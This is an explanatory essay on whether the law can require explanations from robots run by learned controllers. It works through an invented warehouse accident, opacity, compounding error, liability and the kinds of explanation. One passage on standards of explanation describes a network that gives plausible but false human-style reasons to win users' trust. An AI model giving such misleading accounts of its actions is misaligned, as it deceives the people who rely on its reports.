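# Explainability as a Legal Requirement for Robots That Learn

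## Learned robot control and the people who need it explained

An explainability requirement is a legal duty to tell people why a machine did something or what it is going to do. This matters especially for robots because a wrong movement can injure people nearby. Factories have used robots since the 1950s, and for most of that time the robots' movements were fairly easy to explain because a programmer had written them down. Some robots now run on a *learned controller* instead. This is software, usually a neural network (a large mathematical function with many adjustable numbers), that engineers have trained, on data or by trial and error, to turn sensor readings into movements. No programmer writes out these movements, so people can't explain them by looking them up in the code.

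The people most exposed are those who work beside a *collaborative robot*, which is meant to share a workspace with people without a fence between them. *Not the Law's First Rodeo* (Leesakul, Clos and Hyde, 2024) points out that the international standards body ISO uses the term for robots that share space with workers, even if they don't collaborate with them. It adds that most such robots in Britain are still kept in cages.

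### A line of code and a trained function

A conventional robot program is a list of instructions. In the language of the Danish robot-arm maker Universal Robots, the command `movel` moves the tool in a straight line to a given position, at a speed and acceleration the programmer sets in the same command. The example in the manual, *The URScript Programming Language for SW5* (2023), sets the speed to 0.25 metres per second (`v=0.25`). The programmer uses if-statements and loops to control when such commands run. Someone who wants the arm to slow down near people writes a condition for it, and anyone who later asks why the arm slowed, or failed to, can start by reading that condition.

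Written programs can confuse people too. In the same manual, Universal Robots warns that a careless calculation of how far a conveyor belt has travelled may lead to exceeded speed limits and other behaviour "difficult to explain and to reproduce". But the mistake is in a line that one person wrote, and once someone finds it, another person can correct it. In *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, Google DeepMind's announcement of its newest robot models, Parada (2026) writes that most robots still follow a fixed program or a person's remote control.

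A learned controller has no such line. The model card for one of them, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), lists what goes in (text, camera images, and numbers for the position of the robot's own body) and what comes out: "Robot actions as numerical values." Between the two stands a function, which engineers write as

$$\pi_\theta(a_{t:t+H} \mid o_{t-T:t},\, C)$$

This is the probability that the controller assigns to a sequence of movements $a$ over the next $H$ time steps, given the recent observations $o$ and an instruction $C$. The parameters $\theta$ are adjustable numbers, ranging from millions in a small network to billions in a large one. Training sets their values, so engineers don't choose them by hand, and no parameter is labelled as the one that controls the robot's speed near people.

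The robot repeats the computation for as long as it works. According to *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* (2026), the model π0, which the American company Physical Intelligence released in 2024, runs about twice a second, and each run takes up to a tenth of a second. Models of this type produce 10 to 50 future movements per run, which the arm carries out in order until the next batch arrives. A short conventional routine usually drives the motors towards each target position. A learned robot therefore still contains ordinary code, but that code only carries out a speed that the network has already set.

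### How engineers train a controller

In *imitation learning*, people show the robot what to do. An operator steers the arm through a task many times by remote control while a computer records the camera images, the joint positions and the operator's commands. A training program then adjusts $\theta$ until the network gives high probability to the operator's commands in each recorded situation. *On the Efficiency of LoRA Fine-Tuning for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes the progression from compact networks trained in this way to models with billions of parameters. A large model that already has general training may need few new demonstrations. Parada gives a typical figure of under 200 for adapting one to an unfamiliar two-armed robot. The network copies habits along with skills. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) observe in *π0.7* that if the robot always does the same thing in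 a certain scene in the training data, the model will often repeat it there and ignore the instruction. An arm trained on demonstrations likewise copies the demonstrators' speed near people, and if none of them ever worked next to a colleague in unusual clothing, the data contain no examples of that situation.

*Reinforcement learning* can replace human demonstrations or continue training after them. The robot tries different actions and learns from the outcomes, as Mahler (2024) defines it in *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*. Engineers supply a score, called the reward. The controller acts in simulation or on a real machine, and the training program makes actions that led to high scores more probable and the others less so. Physical Intelligence used the method in November 2025 to raise the success rate and throughput of the π*0.6 model, and by March 2026 had a version that improved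 precise tasks with a few hours of data. If the reward is based on parcels per hour, a faster hand-over scores higher, and the effect on the person who takes the parcel counts only if an engineer included a term for it.

The *vision-language-action model* is the leading approach in 2026 to robots that handle objects. Engineers take a network already trained on images and text, much of it from the web, and train it further on robot data so that it can use what it learned about mugs or the word "leftmost" to control movement. One current example, Physical Intelligence's π0.7 from April 2026, has about five billion parameters. It takes in up to four camera views, the joint positions and a written prompt, and outputs 50 steps of movement, which last one second on most of the company's robots. The robot executes the first 15 or 25 steps before switching to a newer batch. The training data mix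 human demonstrations, videos of people, failed attempts and recordings of earlier models trained with reinforcement learning.

The prompt for π0.7 can include a speed. Ai and colleagues print a sample prompt for peeling vegetables that includes "Speed: 8000". The figure is the length of the whole task in time steps, about 160 seconds on a robot that takes 50 steps a second. The network was trained on faster and slower recordings labelled with such figures, and it moves the arm at a pace to match. The figure is therefore a request, and unlike `v=0.25` it does not hold the arm below any particular number of metres per second.

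Even the makers have trouble finding out where a behaviour came from. *π0.7* (2026), Physical Intelligence's account of its model for general readers, describes how the team tried to trace what the model had learned about air fryers. They had full access to the training data, but after a lot of searching they found only two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer and some material in a public dataset. They think general web data probably contributed as well.

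Models of this type are already used in warehouses. Constantin (2026), in *Nomagic puts an AI brain into live warehouse robots*, reports that the Warsaw company Nomagic has deployed one in paying customers' live operations and, by the company's own count, roughly halved the rate of calls for human help caused by its robots. That figure covers stoppages and does not measure how safely the arms move around people.

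### Controllers that stop learning and controllers that go on

Engineers can *freeze* a controller before sale, fixing its parameters permanently, or let it keep learning in use. A robot that keeps learning has different parameters in its second year from those it was sold with. The EU's AI Act covers both kinds of controller. As Mahler notes, it defines an AI system as one that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", and the word "may" means that a system does not have to adapt to be covered.

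Freezing a learned controller fixes how it maps inputs to actions, but the robot's behaviour still varies with those inputs, which can include earlier observations. π0.7 can take in up to six earlier images per camera, a second apart, so an arm with a frozen controller can move differently in the same scene depending on what happened just before. Freezing still helps anyone who has to test the machine, because the controller tested in the laboratory is the same one used in the warehouse.

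In practice the distinction is less clear, because makers replace one frozen version with another. On Physical Intelligence's website, a firm that packs online orders with robots describes marked gains in throughput and reliability with each generation from π0 to π0.5 to π0.6. π0.7 was trained partly on recordings of its predecessors from Physical Intelligence's own trials. A robot's behaviour on the packing line can therefore change even if no version learns anything there. A worker who has got used to an arm in spring may find the same arm run by a different controller in autumn.

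### An invented accident

The example from here on is an invented accident. A warehouse arm hands parcels to a worker. It normally moves at 0.2 metres per second near people, but one afternoon it moves at 0.9 metres per second and breaks the worker's wrist. At four and a half times the usual speed, the arm carries about twenty times the usual kinetic energy, which grows with the square of speed. A learned controller set the speed. The person detector, also a learned network, was meant to slow the arm, but it wrongly estimated the distance to the worker's reflective sleeve.

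Leesakul and colleagues list controlling the arm's speed as a worker approaches among the protective measures that ISO defines for collaborative robots. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) describes such an arm, which shared a workspace with a person while a depth camera located points on the person's body. The arm slowed or stopped depending on the distance to those points. The paper acknowledges that the system can get that distance wrong when something blocks the camera's view.

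The closest real evidence about the sleeve comes from cars. *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), from the American Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, describes tests in which three 2023 models were driven at a pedestrian dummy in the dark at 25 miles an hour. When the dummy wore reflective strips on its limbs, the Honda and the Mazda did not slow at all. The Subaru stopped short of the dummy in every trial except one, in which the dummy also wore the strips. The researchers suspect that the moving strips confused the sensors, but they do not know why. Roads at night are very different from a warehouse, and the Subaru's results show that the failure is avoidable. Still, the test makes it credible that high-visibility clothing can make a person harder for a machine to detect.

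An engineer could fairly object, up to a point, that this is bad design and that a fixed speed limit would have saved the wrist whatever the two networks computed. Google DeepMind recommends surrounding its model with separate low-level controllers and hardware safety mechanisms. The company's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes its learned models' ability to notice people and stop as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". But a permanent speed limit would slow the arm even when the aisle is empty, and limiting speed only near people requires a way to detect them. A maker could use a simpler sensor, such as a light curtain, but an arm that hands parcels to people has to let their hands through. Better design would make such accidents rarer, but people would still have questions when one happened.

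### Who is asking

The regulator wants to know, before anyone is injured, whether this model may be sold. The decision covers every arm of the type in every warehouse that might buy one, so an account of what happened on one afternoon helps only a little. The regulator would learn more from how the detector performs with reflective clothing in general, and from the top speed at which the controller moves the arm when someone is close.

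A court looks back at a single event and has to decide who answers for the injury. Candidates include the company that built the arm, whoever trained the two networks, and the warehouse that used them. Leesakul and colleagues argue that a robot's capacity to learn makes it hard to tell whether an error came from the system's own decision or from malpractice by a developer, operator or producer, and they see a risk that no human is responsible. The invented case is harder still because the injury depended on both networks. The controller was moving the arm fast, and the detector's error meant that the arm did not slow down. *Encoding the Enforcement of Safety Standards into Smart Robots* (Vecellio Segate and Daly, 2023) lists this problem, poor integration between perception software and learning software, among the causes of accidents with collaborative robots. The number of possible defendants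 is also growing. Since October 2026, Physical Intelligence has let outside firms train its models further on their own data and run them from the cloud on their own robots.

After the wrist has healed, the worker returns to the same station and wants to know what the arm will do next. The answer has to come early enough for the worker to move a hand, and in a form the worker can understand while holding a parcel. According to Mahler, the European Parliament said in 2017 that collaboration between people and robots should be based on predictability and the human's ability to direct the robot.

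Suppose the maker announces that reflections from the sleeve caused the detector to make an error. A court can use that explanation if it is true. The regulator still does not know how many other garments have the same effect. The worker can stop wearing the sleeve but still does not know what else might set off the arm. Vecellio Segate and Daly write of the "black-box unforeseeability" of such robots, which combines two complaints, that people cannot tell why the machine acted and that they cannot predict how it will act. Makers may not yet be able to give some of the answers that the regulator, the court and the worker want. Can the law require answers anyway, and if so, which ones?

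## Opacity and unforeseeability as separate problems

Vecellio Segate and Daly's phrase "black-box unforeseeability" combines two problems that can occur separately. *Opacity* means that people cannot tell why a system produced a given output, and *unforeseeability* means that they cannot predict what it will do in a given situation. Both vary from person to person. An engineer with the training data may find a robot arm less opaque than a judge does, and a worker who has stood beside it for a year may predict its behaviour better than the engineer. Fernández Llorca et al. (2025), writing about AI in road vehicles, list unpredictability and opacity as separate characteristics. In *All Agents Created Equal?*, an article on product liability, Lerch similarly distinguishes a system's behaviour (how its outputs depend on its inputs) from its reasoning (the steps in between).

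A double pendulum, which is one rod hanging from the end of another, is unforeseeable without being opaque. Its equations of motion fit on a page and explain why it moves as it does. But at large swings nobody can predict where it will be in a minute, because any error in measuring its starting position grows exponentially. If the error grows tenfold every second, measuring the starting position a thousand times more precisely extends the accurate forecast by only three seconds.

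Suppose a neural network that drives a car has stopped at all hundred thousand red lights where engineers tested it, in rain and in low sun. A passenger can predict that it will stop at the next one, so its behavior at red lights is foreseeable. The network is still opaque, because nobody can find the reason it stops among its millions of parameters. It may be responding partly to the brake lights of other cars.

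That confidence rests on trials, and it is justified only to the extent that the next light resembles those already tried. With a written program, an engineer can read the condition and work out what the car will do at a light nobody has tested. With the network, the engineer must rely mostly on testing. Lerch points out that such systems only approximate the right answer, so nobody can be sure of them on every input without testing every input, which is impossible in most fields. Opacity doesn't imply unforeseeability, but it removes one way of overcoming it.

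### Forms of opacity

Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016) distinguishes three forms of opacity in systems that classify and rank, such as spam filters and credit scoring. One is secrecy by a company or a state, which a law can end by ordering disclosure. Another is a lack of technical literacy. A warehouse worker who receives a robot arm's source code can't understand it, and neither can most judges, but an expert can help them.

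The remaining form of opacity comes from machine learning itself. A computation over millions of numbers at once doesn't break down into steps that match human reasons, so even an expert with full access can fail to understand it, as Physical Intelligence's engineers did in the air fryer case.

For this reason, Vecellio Segate and Daly doubt that publishing a robot's code would help much. They call the result "cosmetic, formalistic transparency" and warn that it may create false confidence in the robot's safety. They are right about publishing code alone, because a learned controller's behaviour depends mostly on its parameters. A regulator would learn more from test results or training data.

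In November 2026, Eriksson's *A Laboratory on the Road*, a study of how European regulators approve self-driving vehicles, added a further form to Burrell's scheme, covering behaviour that emerges from interaction with an open physical environment. Engineers cannot fully inspect or verify a car's behaviour in a laboratory because it depends on the road as well as on the software.

Much of what Eriksson adds is unforeseeability, by the definitions used here. Someone who could read every parameter in the warehouse arm would still not know which sleeves, lamps and people it would encounter. But it also involves some opacity, because the cause of an injury may lie in a combination of light, clothing and movement that an investigator who studies only the network will miss.

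### Why learned control is hard to foresee

Some situations are unlike anything in the training data. *Mutual Benefit* (2024), a paper on sharing data from autonomous vehicles, gives the example of a "woman in [an] electric wheelchair chasing a duck with a broom", which no plausible simulation would have included. A controller may still cope with something new, as when a car with no training on ducks and brooms stops for an obstacle, but engineers can't tell from the network whether it will. An input unlike the training data may also look ordinary to people, as the reflective sleeve did to everyone in the warehouse.

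People also adapt to the machine. In *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity*, Perry and Ammari (2026) interviewed 16 drivers of semi-autonomous cars in the United States. The drivers had developed folk theories, or homemade explanations, for behaviour that contradicted their expectations. Sixteen interviews can't show how common this is, but a folk theory can change how someone acts around a robot. A worker who believes that a robot arm always slows down for a hand will start to reach in sooner, and the maker may have tested the arm only with people who had not yet formed that belief. A robot can also adapt to a worker's habits. Vecellio Segate and Daly imagine a robot that has categorised a worker by a habitual path, and an accident on the day the worker walks a different way.

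A robot's actions also affect its next input, whereas a spam filter that misfiles one message receives the same next message regardless. If a robot arm reaches two centimetres too far to the left, its next camera image comes from a position that no demonstrator ever put it in, which makes another mistake more likely. Engineers call the result *compounding error* and have worked out how bad it can get for controllers trained on demonstrations.

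### How small errors grow

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out the worst case. Suppose a controller picks the wrong action with probability $\epsilon$ per step, measured in the situations that the human demonstrator got into. Let each step cost between 0 and 1. Over $T$ steps,

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + \epsilon T^2$$

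where $J$ is the expected total cost, $\hat\pi$ the controller and $\pi^*$ the demonstrator. If mistakes had no effect on later inputs, the extra cost would be at most $\epsilon T$. The additional factor of $T$ has a simple origin. The chance that the controller leaves the demonstrator's path at some point in the run is at most $\epsilon T$. Once it has left, it is in situations for which it has no training, and at worst it gets every remaining step wrong, which costs up to $T$. Multiplying the two gives $\epsilon T^2$.

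With an error rate of 0.001 and a run of 100 steps, there is an average of 0.1 extra bad steps per run if errors don't compound, or one in every ten runs. In the worst case the average is ten per run, which happens if one run in ten goes wrong at the very start and never recovers. If mistakes are equally likely at every step, the average is nearer five, because a late mistake affects fewer steps. On a robot that takes 50 steps a second, 100 steps last two seconds. After 20 seconds the worst-case bound equals the total number of steps, and from then on it puts no limit on how many of them can be bad.

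This bound is useful when the controller can match the demonstrator's choice exactly most of the time, which is realistic for pressing a button but not for choosing a speed in metres per second. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that with continuous actions the error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a stable system, where the effect of a push dies away by itself. In the proof, the demonstrations fit two different systems, and the corrections that steady one destabilise the other. The learner has too little data to tell which system it is in. In a simulation built to be hard in this way, sending no commands at all eventually worked better than every learned controller tested.

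Their proof covers fairly simple controllers trained on narrow demonstrations, and engineers have since moved beyond these. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) examines two remedies: having the robot carry out movements in batches and gathering more varied data. But the robot doesn't use new images during a batch. An arm that executes 25 steps at 50 steps a second goes half a second without one, and at 0.9 metres per second it moves 45 centimetres in that time.

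The importance of compounding errors on real robots is less settled than the theorems might suggest. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) asked in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* why long batches of actions help at all. In a direct comparison on a simulated furniture-assembly task, compounding errors mattered less than the demonstrators' memory. People act partly on what they saw and did a moment ago, and a controller that receives only the last image or two lacks that information. When the researchers gave controllers a long enough record of past observations, the best performers were those that used new images most often.

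The standard remedy for compounding errors is DAgger (dataset aggregation), a training method that Ross and colleagues introduced. Engineers train a controller on demonstrations and let it run. An expert then supplies the right action for each situation the controller reached, and the engineers add these examples to the data, retrain the controller and repeat. If the controller reaches an error rate of $\epsilon$ in the situations its own actions lead to, the extra loss is at most $u\epsilon T$, where $u$ is the most loss a single mistake can add if the expert takes over straight afterwards. With $u = 1$, the worst case in the example falls from 10 to 0.1. The method is still in use. *DeMaVLA* (2026) describes a two-armed clothes-folding robot trained with a variant in which a human operator takes over when needed, corrects the robot and hands back control.

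For a robot that works near people, a lot depends on $u$, which is small if the expert can get back on course within a few steps, as with a badly gripped parcel. If a mistake can't be undone, as with a broken wrist, $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the advantage disappears. Collecting the corrections also requires letting a half-trained arm make mistakes, which nobody should do with a person's hand in the way. Vecellio Segate and Daly describe a similar circular problem in testing. Realistic trials with people are riskier when it is hard to foresee what a robot will do, so the robots that most need such trials are likely to get the fewest.

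### Unforeseeable by design

European product liability law has generally let producers escape liability for a defect that nobody could have discovered when they put the product on the market. Vecellio Segate and Daly argue that the unforeseeability of a learning robot is something else. Their argument can be set out in five steps:

1. The defence concerns unknowable defects, which science could not yet reveal at the time of sale.
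2. The behaviour of a learning robot is by definition unforeseeable to its programmers, "albeit within certain boundaries".
3. Producers already know of this limitation when they sell the robot.
4. Their inability to say what the robot will do therefore comes from the design, whatever science discovers later.
5. Whether society should accept machines designed in this way is a question for policymakers, so at least part of the burden should shift to the regulators who allow them onto the market.

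The distinction between an unknown defect and a known limitation seems sound. A company that sells a robot arm knowing it will sometimes act unpredictably is in a different position from one whose steel had a flaw that no instrument could detect at the time. It is less clear why the burden should then shift towards regulators, since knowing about a risk is normally a reason to expect more of the maker. Vecellio Segate and Daly partly answer this objection by holding programmers responsible for failing to build in appropriate limits on learning, though not for the outcomes of that learning.

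"By definition" also claims too much. Engineers can freeze a controller, test it and narrow its range of behavior, and Vecellio Segate and Daly accept that the extent of the limitation may change over time. High-visibility clothing is common in warehouses, and in the invented accident, a test with a few reflective garments would probably have exposed the detector's error. If the maker blamed the inherent unforeseeability of machine learning, it would be using a general truth about the technology to excuse its failure to run that test.

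A more direct objection is that anyone could have predicted that a powerful arm working near people might hit someone and break a bone, even though nobody could have predicted that this arm would move at 0.9 metres per second that afternoon. British negligence law has long accepted similar reasoning. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen left an open manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A lamp fell in and exploded, and a boy was badly burned. The explosion was unforeseeable, but the House of Lords held that burns were a foreseeable kind of injury and that this was enough.

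The objection succeeds on the question of precautions. A maker doesn't need to predict a particular movement to limit the arm's force and speed. Vecellio Segate and Daly's own advice on testing supports this, since they would plan for the most extreme actions a machine could technically learn, beyond those it is programmed to perform. An engineer can find an arm's top speed from its motors and gearing without understanding the network.

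But even when the kind of harm is foreseeable, a regulator still needs to know how often it will happen, and a worker needs to know whether to move a hand now. The kind of harm can also be unexpected. Vecellio Segate and Daly imagine a robot that adapts its spoken instructions to the language of its regular colleagues and so confuses a temporary replacement. A safety engineer thinking about collisions could easily miss that risk.

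### What an explanation can cure

An explanation answers "why", so it can remedy opacity, but the pendulum shows that this may do little for prediction. An explanation helps people foresee what a robot will do only if it also holds in situations beyond the one it was given for, and if they can recognise those situations in time. A worker who is told that the detector misjudges the distance to reflective fabric can look down and check a sleeve. It might be just as true that the detector misjudges the distance when light from the loading door strikes a strip at a shallow angle, but nobody holding a parcel could act on that explanation.

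Even with a perfect explanation of the network, much of the arm's behavior would remain unforeseeable, because it depends on what the arm encounters and how people behave around it. Wider testing and training on the controller's own mistakes can reduce this unforeseeability, and a speed cap limits the harm the arm can do even if nobody can explain its behavior.

Lerch argues that only a system's behaviour matters for liability, not its internal states. Behaviour may be enough to establish that the arm hit the worker too fast, but it won't settle whether the detector or the speed controller was at fault. If two companies trained them, somebody will have to find out what happened between the camera image and the blow.

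## What counts as an explanation of a robot's action

If the injured worker's lawyer asked the maker of the warehouse arm for an explanation, the maker could send the arm's source code, a log from that afternoon, a brochure with test results, or a certificate. Each might help someone, but the worker still wouldn't know why the arm sped up.

*Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) defines an explanation as a description, in terms people can understand, of how a decision-maker got from particular inputs to a particular conclusion. It says an explanation should answer at least one of three questions: what the main factors were, whether changing one of them would have changed the outcome, and why two similar cases came out differently. For robots the definition has to be a little wider, because someone working with a robot arm also wants to know what it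 is about to do. Here, an *explanation* means an account, given to a particular person for a particular purpose, of why a robot did or will do something.

### What makers may offer instead

Source code does not meet this definition because most recipients cannot work out the reason from the code. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, took a similar view of credit scoring in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be concise and intelligible enough. The court was applying data protection law, which has little to do with the speed of a robot arm, but the same reasoning applies just as well to the arm's parameters.

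A log, or *event record*, is a time-stamped list of what the robot sensed, computed and did. People can use it as evidence to build an explanation. Suppose the arm's log shows that the detector put the worker two metres away, when the true distance was 40 centimetres, and that the controller then commanded a speed of 0.9 metres per second. The log establishes the order of events but not whether the wrong distance caused the speed, since the controller might have moved the arm just as fast with the right one. To find out, someone has to rerun the controller on the same recorded inputs with only the distance changed. Doshi-Velez and colleagues recommend that designers store the data from each decision for this reason.

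Doshi-Velez and colleagues point out that one cannot assign blame for a single decision from statistics about a system's overall performance. The maker would therefore not explain the arm's action by reporting that its detector finds 99.9 per cent of people in tests.

People can easily mistake a justification for an explanation. *How should an explanation be?* (Bringas Colmenarejo, State and Comandé, 2025) distinguishes descriptive explanations, which describe how a system reached its decision, from normative justifications, which show that the decision was lawful and fair. If a robot arm speeds up, "The arm complied with the safety standard" is a justification. It could be true even if the maker has no idea why the arm sped up. A complete explanation could show that the maker was at fault.

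*After-the-fact explanations* come from a second method applied to an unreadable system. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) objects that they show which inputs influenced a result but not whether the reasoning is defensible by any explicit standard. This is true, but an explanation does not have to justify the action. If a court knows why the arm moved at 0.9 metres per second, it can decide for itself whether that was acceptable.

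### Five questions about one accident

The broadest question is how the controller works in general, and engineers call the answer a *global* explanation. The maker might say that the controller sets the speed from camera images, joint positions and the distance to the nearest person, and that it usually slows down when that distance is short. This answer is equally true of the days when nobody was hurt. A *local* explanation covers a single decision, such as why the arm moved so fast that afternoon. The maker might say that the detector put the worker two metres away, and that the controller moves the arm at about 0.9 metres per second when the nearest person is at that distance.

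Even a local question can be ambiguous. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) quotes the psychologist Denis Hilton: "Every why question has an implicit rather than built into it." A *contrastive* explanation makes the alternative explicit. The arm moved at 0.9 metres per second rather than 0.2 because the detector got the distance wrong. It kept moving rather than stopping altogether, perhaps because the arm has to hand people parcels and so nobody had built in a stop at close range. It hit this worker rather than the colleague who had taken parcels all morning because the colleague wore a plain sleeve. All three explanations can be true at once, so a maker that only has to "explain the accident" can pick the one that suits it. A legal duty would work better if it let the person asking choose the contrast.

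A *counterfactual* explanation tells people what would have had to be different for the arm to slow down. *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (2025) gives such answers in two parts, a reason and a change that would have led to the other outcome. In its example, a robot ends a memory exercise after a wrong answer, and a caregiver asks why it didn't repeat the sequence. The reason is that the robot's estimate of the user's frustration stood at 0.8. At 0.7 or lower, the robot would have repeated the sequence. An answer of the same form for the warehouse arm might be

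$$R:\ d = 2.0\ \text{m}, \qquad C:\ (d \le 0.8\ \text{m} \;\Rightarrow\; v = 0.2\ \text{m/s})$$

where $R$ is the reason, $C$ the counterfactual, $d$ the detector's estimate of the distance and $v$ the arm's speed. The memory robot runs on a behaviour tree, a kind of flowchart of conditions and actions, so its threshold is there to look up. With a learned controller, engineers would have to find the 0.8 by trying different inputs, and it might change with the lighting or the size of the parcel.

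According to *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (2026), a review of explanation in robotics, people should be able to act on a counterfactual. The worker can't change the detector's estimate but can change a sleeve, so "with a plain sleeve, the arm would have slowed down" is more useful than a counterfactual about the estimate. It also suggests that the worker caused the accident. "If we had trained the detector on reflective fabric, the arm would have slowed down" may be just as true, but a maker facing a lawsuit is less likely to volunteer it. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) deals with this situation, where the people giving and receiving the explanation have opposing interests.

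Finally, the worker may ask what the arm intends to do next. A robot has intentions at least in the limited sense that its computer holds movements it has not yet carried out. An answer might be, "It will reach 30 centimetres towards you at 0.2 metres per second." But a controller like π0.7 switches to a newer batch of movements after half a second at most, so the part of the answer that covers later movement is a prediction of what the controller will compute.

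### Standards that pull apart

An explanation is *faithful* to the degree that it reports what produced the action. It should also be comprehensible, complete and timely, and it should help people contest a decision or correct a fault. An explanation can meet some of these standards very well and fail the others.

A full list of the controller's parameters describes the network completely and accurately, but it does not explain what the robot did with the sleeve. It would also take a person about 158 years to read the five billion parameters in π0.7 at one per second.

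An explanation can also be easy to understand but false. *Rationalization* (2017) describes a network that produces the reasons a human would probably give if the human were controlling the robot. The paper accepts that these reasons "need not accurately reflect the true decision-making process", and hypothesises that they will increase users' trust. For the arm, such a network might produce "I sped up because you had stepped back", which anyone can understand but which is false. Something similar may have happened in the Austrian credit case. The Vienna court that referred the case saw clear signs that the company's information was wrong, because it showed the customer to have very good credit although the actual assessment had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month.

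Engineers can measure faithfulness, which they also call fidelity. Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues define it as the share of cases in which the explanation predicts the same output as the model. Suppose the explanation is "the arm slows to 0.2 metres per second whenever a person is within 0.8 metres", and engineers check it against 1,000 recorded scenes with a person that close. If the arm slowed down in 980 of them, the fidelity is 98 per cent. But if the other 20 are the only scenes with reflective clothing, the fidelity for people wearing it is zero. Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues capture such differences with *homogeneity*, which compares fidelity across groups. They also distinguish fidelity from *accuracy*, which compares the explanation's predictions with the right answer. The arm should have slowed down in all 1,000 scenes, so the explanation is perfectly accurate, even though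 it wrongly predicts what the arm did in the 20 scenes where it failed to slow down and could have broken someone's wrist.

A more complete explanation is harder to understand, because each condition added to a rule makes the rule more exact but also harder to remember. Whether the explanation arrives in time is a separate question. In the accident, even a true and simple explanation would have reached the worker too late, although a court could wait months for it.

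An explanation's usefulness depends on what the recipient can do with it. In the credit case, the Court of Justice held that the main purpose of the information was to let people express their view of an automated decision and contest it. Its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), suggests telling them how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. For the warehouse arm, the explanation "the detector misjudges reflective fabric" would also help the lawyer request the right test records and help the maker retrain the detector.

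### What lawyers and engineers need from each other

In *A Vision on What Explanations of Autonomous Systems are of Interest to Lawyers*, Buiten, Dennis and Schwammberger use what a claimant has to prove to work out which explanations are needed. A claimant suing the producer must prove that the machine had a defect, such as a failed sensor or poor training for the setting, and that the defect caused the harm. Failure rates across all machines of that type may help. A claimant suing the system's user, here the warehouse, must show fault. The court may then ask when the warehouse could rely on the arm and whether anyone could override it.

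Courts therefore need an account of the accident itself, but Buiten and colleagues add what they call second-order explanations, meaning evidence of what the maker told users and regulators beforehand. A warning about reflective clothing in the manual would strengthen the case against the warehouse, while omitting a problem the maker knew about would strengthen the case against the maker. These explanations require no insight into the network, so a maker can't withhold them on the ground that neural networks are opaque. Buiten and colleagues want to rule out the defence "It's Artificial Intelligence, so we don't know" and make producers explain how they dealt with unpredictability. Their paper is a research agenda and includes no survey of lawyers, but its list of explanations follows closely from the elements of a claim.

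Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues match five legal requirements, drawn mainly from EU law, with five technical ones.

| Legal requirement | What it asks of an explanation | Technical counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Normativity | It contains what the applicable law demands | Guides the choice of method |
| Purposefulness | It serves the law's aim, such as letting people contest a decision | Guides the choice of method |
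| Truthfulness | It is accurate and complete, without manipulation | Fidelity, accuracy, homogeneity, and robustness (similar cases get similar explanations) |
| Intelligibility | People can understand its language and presentation | Complexity, for example the number of conditions in a rule |
| Accessibility | People can find or obtain it easily | None in the explanation itself |

The order of work matters as much as the pairs. Engineers start with the law and choose a method that can supply what it requires. They build the explanation, check it against the technical measures, and then check whether it satisfies the law. If it doesn't, they start again. This is better than the common practice of picking a familiar method and hoping that its output will count as an explanation. But the mapping doesn't give makers a fidelity score that is truthful enough, because on its account the legal requirements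 can't be measured numerically. It is also aimed at decisions such as loans, and none of its ten requirements concerns how quickly an explanation is delivered, which is a serious omission for someone standing beside a moving robot arm.

### Whether people do any better

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) worry in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that people hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. On this view, people also reconstruct their reasons after deciding, so demanding more from a machine would be unfair.

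An experiment supports the premise. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. In three of the 15 pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the face they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the swap at the time in only 13 per cent of these trials. In the rest, most of them explained a choice they hadn't made, sometimes citing features that only the rejected face had. Independent raters found these reasons as confident and detailed as those given for real choices.

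Newer evidence gives more support to people's accounts of their own choices. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had participants choose repeatedly between homes or films that differed in nine attributes, then say how much each attribute had mattered. Their reports matched the weights inferred from their choices well, with average correlations from 0.57 for films to 0.86 for homes (1 would be a perfect match). Other people who saw all the same choices estimated the weights less accurately, so the participants probably weren't just guessing from their own behaviour. But only 35 to 47 per cent correctly identified the method they had used to decide. The researchers had also told participants to pay attention to how they chose, and a forklift driver who swerves into a colleague has no time to do that.

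The law could have grounds to treat human reasons differently from a robot's even if they were no more faithful. A lawyer can cross-examine the driver and compare the answers with what witnesses saw. The driver can lose a job or owe damages, and giving a reason in front of colleagues creates some pressure to act consistently with it. A program that explains a controller's output normally doesn't change the controller, so the arm will misjudge the next reflective sleeve too. Since nobody can hold the arm responsible, the duty to explain has to fall on the people who built or deployed it.

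Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, grants that people are opaque but replies that their opacity is stable and similar from person to person, while that of AI systems varies and changes quickly. This fits the warehouse well. Everyone there knows to watch for tired or distracted colleagues, but nobody had learned to watch for a robot that misjudges a shiny sleeve to be two metres away.

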